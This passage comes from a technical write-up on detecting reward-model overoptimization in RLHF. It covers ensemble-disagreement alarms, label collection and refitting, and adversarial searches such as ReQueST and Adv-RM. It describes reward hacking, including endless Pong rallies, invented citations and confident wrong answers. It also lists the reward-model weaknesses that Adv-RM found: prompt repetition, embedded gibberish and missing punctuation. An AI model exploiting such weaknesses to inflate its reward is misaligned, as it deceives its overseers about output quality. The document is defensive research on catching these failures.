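- A random group receives the same number of labeled pairs, generated tokens and reward-model calls. It shows whether choosing by disagreement helps at all.
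- A length-matched group has prompts and responses as long as those in the disagreement group. If it does equally well, the gain may come from longer text.
- A reward-matched group has the same distribution of initial ensemble scores. If it does equally well, the rule may only be finding hard examples.
- A group matched on update size changes the policy's weights by as much as the disagreement group does. If it does equally well, the selected data may only be causing larger training steps.

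They also propose repeating the comparison with labels based on the ensemble's lowest score instead of its mean, to check whether the result depends on how the ensemble combines its scores.

The training seed should be the unit of analysis, because 120 prompts answered by one trained policy are not 120 independent experiments. Within each seed, every group should start from the same checkpoint and be evaluated on the same prompts. For the final scores, Afrin and Shihab recommend evidence from outside the ensemble, such as exact answers to math problems or unit tests for code.

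A test of query selection also needs labels from outside the ensemble. If people supply them, the developer should record how long each answer takes, because a rule that halves the number of labels saves no labeling time if the disputed pairs it selects take twice as long to judge.

To show that disagreement makes no useful difference, the developer would have to decide on the smallest gain or loss that matters before seeing any results, and the whole confidence interval would have to lie between those limits. A nonsignificant result would not be enough. If a difference of 0.02 mattered, the interval would have to fit between −0.02 and 0.02, and the pilot's interval is more than twice as wide as that range.

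## Collecting labels after an alarm and refitting the reward models

When disagreement sets off an alarm, the flagged outputs are also natural candidates for human labels. A developer can therefore join monitoring, stopping and query selection into one loop:

1. Disagreement passes the threshold and the run pauses.
2. The developer pairs flagged outputs with other responses to the same prompts and sends the pairs to people.
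3. The developer refits every ensemble member with the new labels.
4. The refitted members score the starting policy's outputs again, which gives a new baseline and threshold.
5. Training resumes with the refitted reward, from the paused policy or an earlier checkpoint.

Collecting new labels and refitting is meant to repair the faulty reward model, which stopping alone leaves unchanged. The experiments below test parts of this process, but none used a disagreement alarm to decide when to collect labels.

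### Why labels have to follow the policy

Christiano and colleagues used clips from an untrained policy for the first quarter of the robot labels and for 500 of the 5,500 labels in each Atari game. They then asked for labels on newer clips at a decreasing rate. In Atari, the rate fell to about half its initial value after 5 million frames and to about a tenth after 45 million. To test whether the later labels mattered, they trained policies with queries only from the start of training.

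These policies did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy moves into situations the early labels don't cover, so the reward predictor captures only part of the true reward. An untrained player rarely wins a point, so the labeled clips probably showed it losing many points and winning few.

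It is unclear whether disagreement would have revealed the problem. If all three predictors had learned that losing a point is bad and none had learned that winning one is good, they would have agreed about the rallies. A fixed minimum rate of labeling, in addition to the labels collected after alarms, gives some protection against such cases.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, one method for training language models collected 25,600 choices at a time, each batch from the latest policy, then refitted the reward model and retrained the policy. It did much better than collecting every choice from the initial policy. Shorter intervals help more, but training new models each time then takes a lot of compute. The paper's ordinary online training eventually collapsed even though labels kept arriving. Adding a small positive constant to the policy's training signal prevented the collapse.

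### What to pair with a flagged output

Suppose the alarm flags an answer with invented citations. If the developer pairs it with another answer from the same policy, both may contain invented citations, and the developer will learn little from the label about whether citations deserve a high score. Comparing two clips of an endless Pong rally would have the same problem.

A response from the starting policy probably lacks the new behavior, but it may be worse in other ways. If people prefer the flagged answer because it is more complete, training on that label will raise the score of answers with citations, invented or not. A response from a checkpoint shortly before the behavior appeared is a closer match. The developer can also remove the citations from the flagged answer and have people compare the two versions, which isolates the behavior but takes more work. With any of these comparisons,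 labelers need time and instructions to check whether the citations exist.

### What repeated refitting gains

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the effect of refitting over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled them in place of people, and a new reward model learned from the labels. A 410-million-parameter policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. The main reward models had only 70 million parameters, and most results are averages over eight seeds.

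In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence if the policy restarted from its original weights each time. This held for every way Wolf and colleagues combined the labels. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

They compared three ways of using the labels:

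- Training on all labels so far, which means 4,000 pairs by the fourth round, gave the highest gold scores.
- Training on an equal-sized sample from every round, 1,000 pairs in total, did less well.
- Training on only the latest 1,000 pairs did slightly worse than the mixed sample.

The last of these methods separates the benefit of collecting new labels as the policy changes from the benefit of having more labels. It used no more labels in the fourth round than in the first, yet it avoided the first round's collapse. This result comes from only four seeds. Keeping every label seems to help mostly by providing more data, since a mixed sample of 1,000 labels barely beat the latest 1,000.

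In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained on only the most recent 3,000 labels so that new labels had enough weight. A developer can get the same effect by keeping every label and drawing the new ones more often. If 400 new labels join 5,000 old ones, they make up about 7% of the training data, but drawing each new label three times as often raises their share to 19%.

These results give little guidance on how many labels to collect after one alarm. A thousand pairs per round worked for very small models with a simulated labeler, but a person taking five minutes per comparison would need about 83 hours to label that many. It is safer to collect a few hundred labels, refit the reward models, and check their accuracy on recent pairs kept out of training before collecting more.

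### Refitting the members and resuming the run

Wolf and colleagues started each new reward model from the same base model with a new random output layer, while Christiano and colleagues kept training the existing predictors. No experiment here compares the two approaches with everything else held equal. Starting again restores some of the random differences between ensemble members, which continued training on the same labels may reduce. It also takes more compute. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* gives about 32 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 192 for a policy run, so refitting five members would take about 160 GPU-hours, less than one policy run.

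The developer should refit all the members with the new labels. If only some are refitted, some of the ensemble's disagreement will come from differences in the members' training data rather than from a lack of data that all the members share.

The choice of starting policy is riskier. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's final policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's outputs had become less varied. If a policy almost never writes a good alternative, the corrected reward has little to reinforce.

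They also tried starting from a weighted average of the policy's weights before and after the previous round. Policies started this way improved steadily, especially with a larger reward model, but the most overoptimized runs didn't recover. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, but it required repeating all of the training.

Wolf and colleagues ran each round to its full length, which in the first round was far past the peak. An alarm that fires early might leave the policy in a much better state, and a checkpoint from before the alarm might be better still. Wolf and colleagues did not test such checkpoints, though they note that early stopping matters more for methods that don't restart from the original policy. Until someone tests them, a reasonable way to choose between the paused policy and an earlier checkpoint would be to do a short trial run from each and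 have people score both.

Before training resumes, the developer needs to recompute the baseline for the alarm threshold, because the refitted reward models give different scores and usually disagree by a different amount. The baseline should still come from the original starting policy's outputs. If it came from the paused policy's outputs, whatever had set off the alarm would count as normal.

### Searching for disagreement before training finds it

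An alarm goes off only when the policy happens to produce an output that the reward models disagree on. Two methods search for such outputs deliberately, one in simulated environments and the other in text.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which generates behavior that no policy has carried out. It first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, using data from random behavior. It then adjusts an imagined trajectory, step by step, to maximize one of four goals:

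- disagreement among four reward models
- predicted reward
- low predicted reward, which tends to produce unsafe behavior
- distance from trajectories that already have labels.

A user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, so this method needs no pairs. A second term in the objective can keep the trajectories realistic. Reddy and colleagues used simulated users and three random seeds.

In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training and near the trap in the test. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines that could only request labels for behavior in the training environment recognized no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The test favors ReQueST by design, since the baselines almost never encountered the trap in training. When the starting point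 stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

The first query chosen for high predicted reward revealed an error. The reward model had been trained on good states up and to the right of the start, and it wrongly predicted high reward past the goal, into the far corner. The query landed in that corner, and the user marked it as neutral. Yet removing this type of query did not reduce the reward model's accuracy in navigation, whereas removing the disagreement queries did. Reddy and colleagues measured accuracy on states spread evenly over the map, which gives little weight to the few states that a reward-seeking agent would exploit. In a car-racing game, removing the low-reward queries hurt most.

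*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* applies a similar idea to language models. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a generator by reinforcement learning to find responses that a target reward model R₁ scores highly and another reward model R₂ scores low. The generator's reward is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise,

where T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting policy's responses, and C is a constant that makes the second case always worse. In the experiments λ was between 8 and 12, so the generator mostly tries to lower the second score while keeping the first above average. With equal weights, the share of successful attacks fell from 93% to 16% in a test with a gold model, probably because the generator could settle for responses that both models liked to different degrees.

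An attack succeeded if the target preferred the generated response to an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. The table gives the success rates against three public reward models. The human judges rated 50 pairs for each model.

| Target | Weakness found | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish inside a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
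| Nemotron 340B | Missing punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Training a policy for too long against the same reward models succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time, according to the human judges.

The next step was to add about 1,000 generated responses to the training data, each marked as worse than an above-average response from the starting policy, and train a new reward model from scratch. Policies trained with the new reward model stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. Two rounds of this procedure worked best. Adding more generated pairs made performance worse, perhaps because they were too similar. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

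Adv-RM doesn't collect these labels from people. It assumes that the disputed response is worse, which the generator's training makes likely. In a test with a gold model, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative one on the generator's responses (−0.70). Part of that difference must come from the generator, which was trained to produce responses that R₂ scores low. An alarm during normal training has no such bias toward bad outputs, so people still need to label the flagged pairs. If a developer automatically rejected every flagged response, the reward models would learn to penalize correct loan calculations along with invented citations.

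### Labels for outputs that the members agree on

Both searches can miss a response that every reward model overrates, as *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* acknowledges for Adv-RM. ReQueST's high-reward queries are a partial exception because they don't depend on disagreement. An alarm-driven loop can similarly send people a random sample of high-reward outputs to label, regardless of how much the reward models disagree on them. Afrin and Shihab proved that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, so detecting one requires labels like these.

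Take an invented budget of 400 labels and two flaws. Invented citations, which three of five members reward, appear in 30% of flagged outputs and 3% of high-reward outputs. Wrong answers in a confident tone, which all five reward, appear in 0.1% of flagged outputs and 6% of high-reward outputs. The expected number of examples in the labeled data is:

| Labels bought | Invented citations | Confident wrong answers |
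|---|---|---|
| 400 flagged | 120 | 0.4 |
| 300 flagged, 100 random high-reward | 93 | 6.3 |
| 400 random high-reward | 12 | 24 |

If the developer moves a quarter of the budget, they get 27 fewer examples of the citation problem, which they can probably do without. The chance of seeing at least one confident wrong answer rises from about 33% to over 99%.

Six examples are enough to notice a problem but probably too few to correct it. Once someone recognizes the pattern, the developer can search for similar answers and buy labels for them. If none of a hundred random labels shows a particular flaw, the developer can be about 95% confident that the flaw affects less than 3% of high-reward outputs. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 labels.

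The search needs a smaller sample if it draws from high-reward outputs, since these are the outputs that training reinforces. If they are the top fifth by reward and contain nearly all of the confident wrong answers, the flaw affects only about 1.2% of outputs overall, so a sample from all outputs would have to be five times as large to find as many of these answers.

Some shared errors can be found with very few labels. In the assistant experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, someone who read ten random replies from late in the run would have found about five lists, compared with about one in ten replies from the preference data.

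When estimating quality, the developer should keep the labels on flagged outputs separate from the other labels. Flagged outputs are selected for being unusual, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of the policy's overall failure rate. The developer can use both groups to refit the reward models.

### Why disagreement can fall while the reward stays wrong

Disagreement on the flagged outputs will usually fall after refitting, because all members have now learned from the same labels on them. Whether the reward improved depends on those labels. Suppose an answer with invented citations has a true quality of −1:

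| | Members' scores | Variance | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refitting | 2, 2, 2, −1, −1 | 2.16 | 1.8 |
| After accurate labels | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| After labels from people who didn't check the citations | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 3 |

The variance drops to zero in both cases. With careless labels, the two members that were right have learned the same mistake as the other three, so the alarm will no longer go off for this behavior.

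Adv-RM's stopping point is ambiguous in the same way. After two rounds its generator could no longer find successful attacks, which could mean that the target had become robust or that the two reward models agreed on the remaining errors. The longer policy runs are better evidence of improvement because judges outside the pair scored them.

A developer can run a similar check after the refit by collecting new labels on a random sample of high-reward outputs. Suppose the refitted members predict that people will prefer these outputs to the starting policy's responses in 90 of 100 comparisons, but people prefer them in only 75. If the predictions were right, the count would typically differ from 90 by about 3 by chance, so a gap of 15 means that the members still overrate the policy, even if they agree closely with each other.

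A good match applies only to the policy that wrote those outputs. In every round that Wolf and colleagues ran, including those with refitted reward models, the proxy and gold score distributions moved apart again as the KL divergence grew. The developer therefore has to repeat the check as training continues, even if no alarm goes off.
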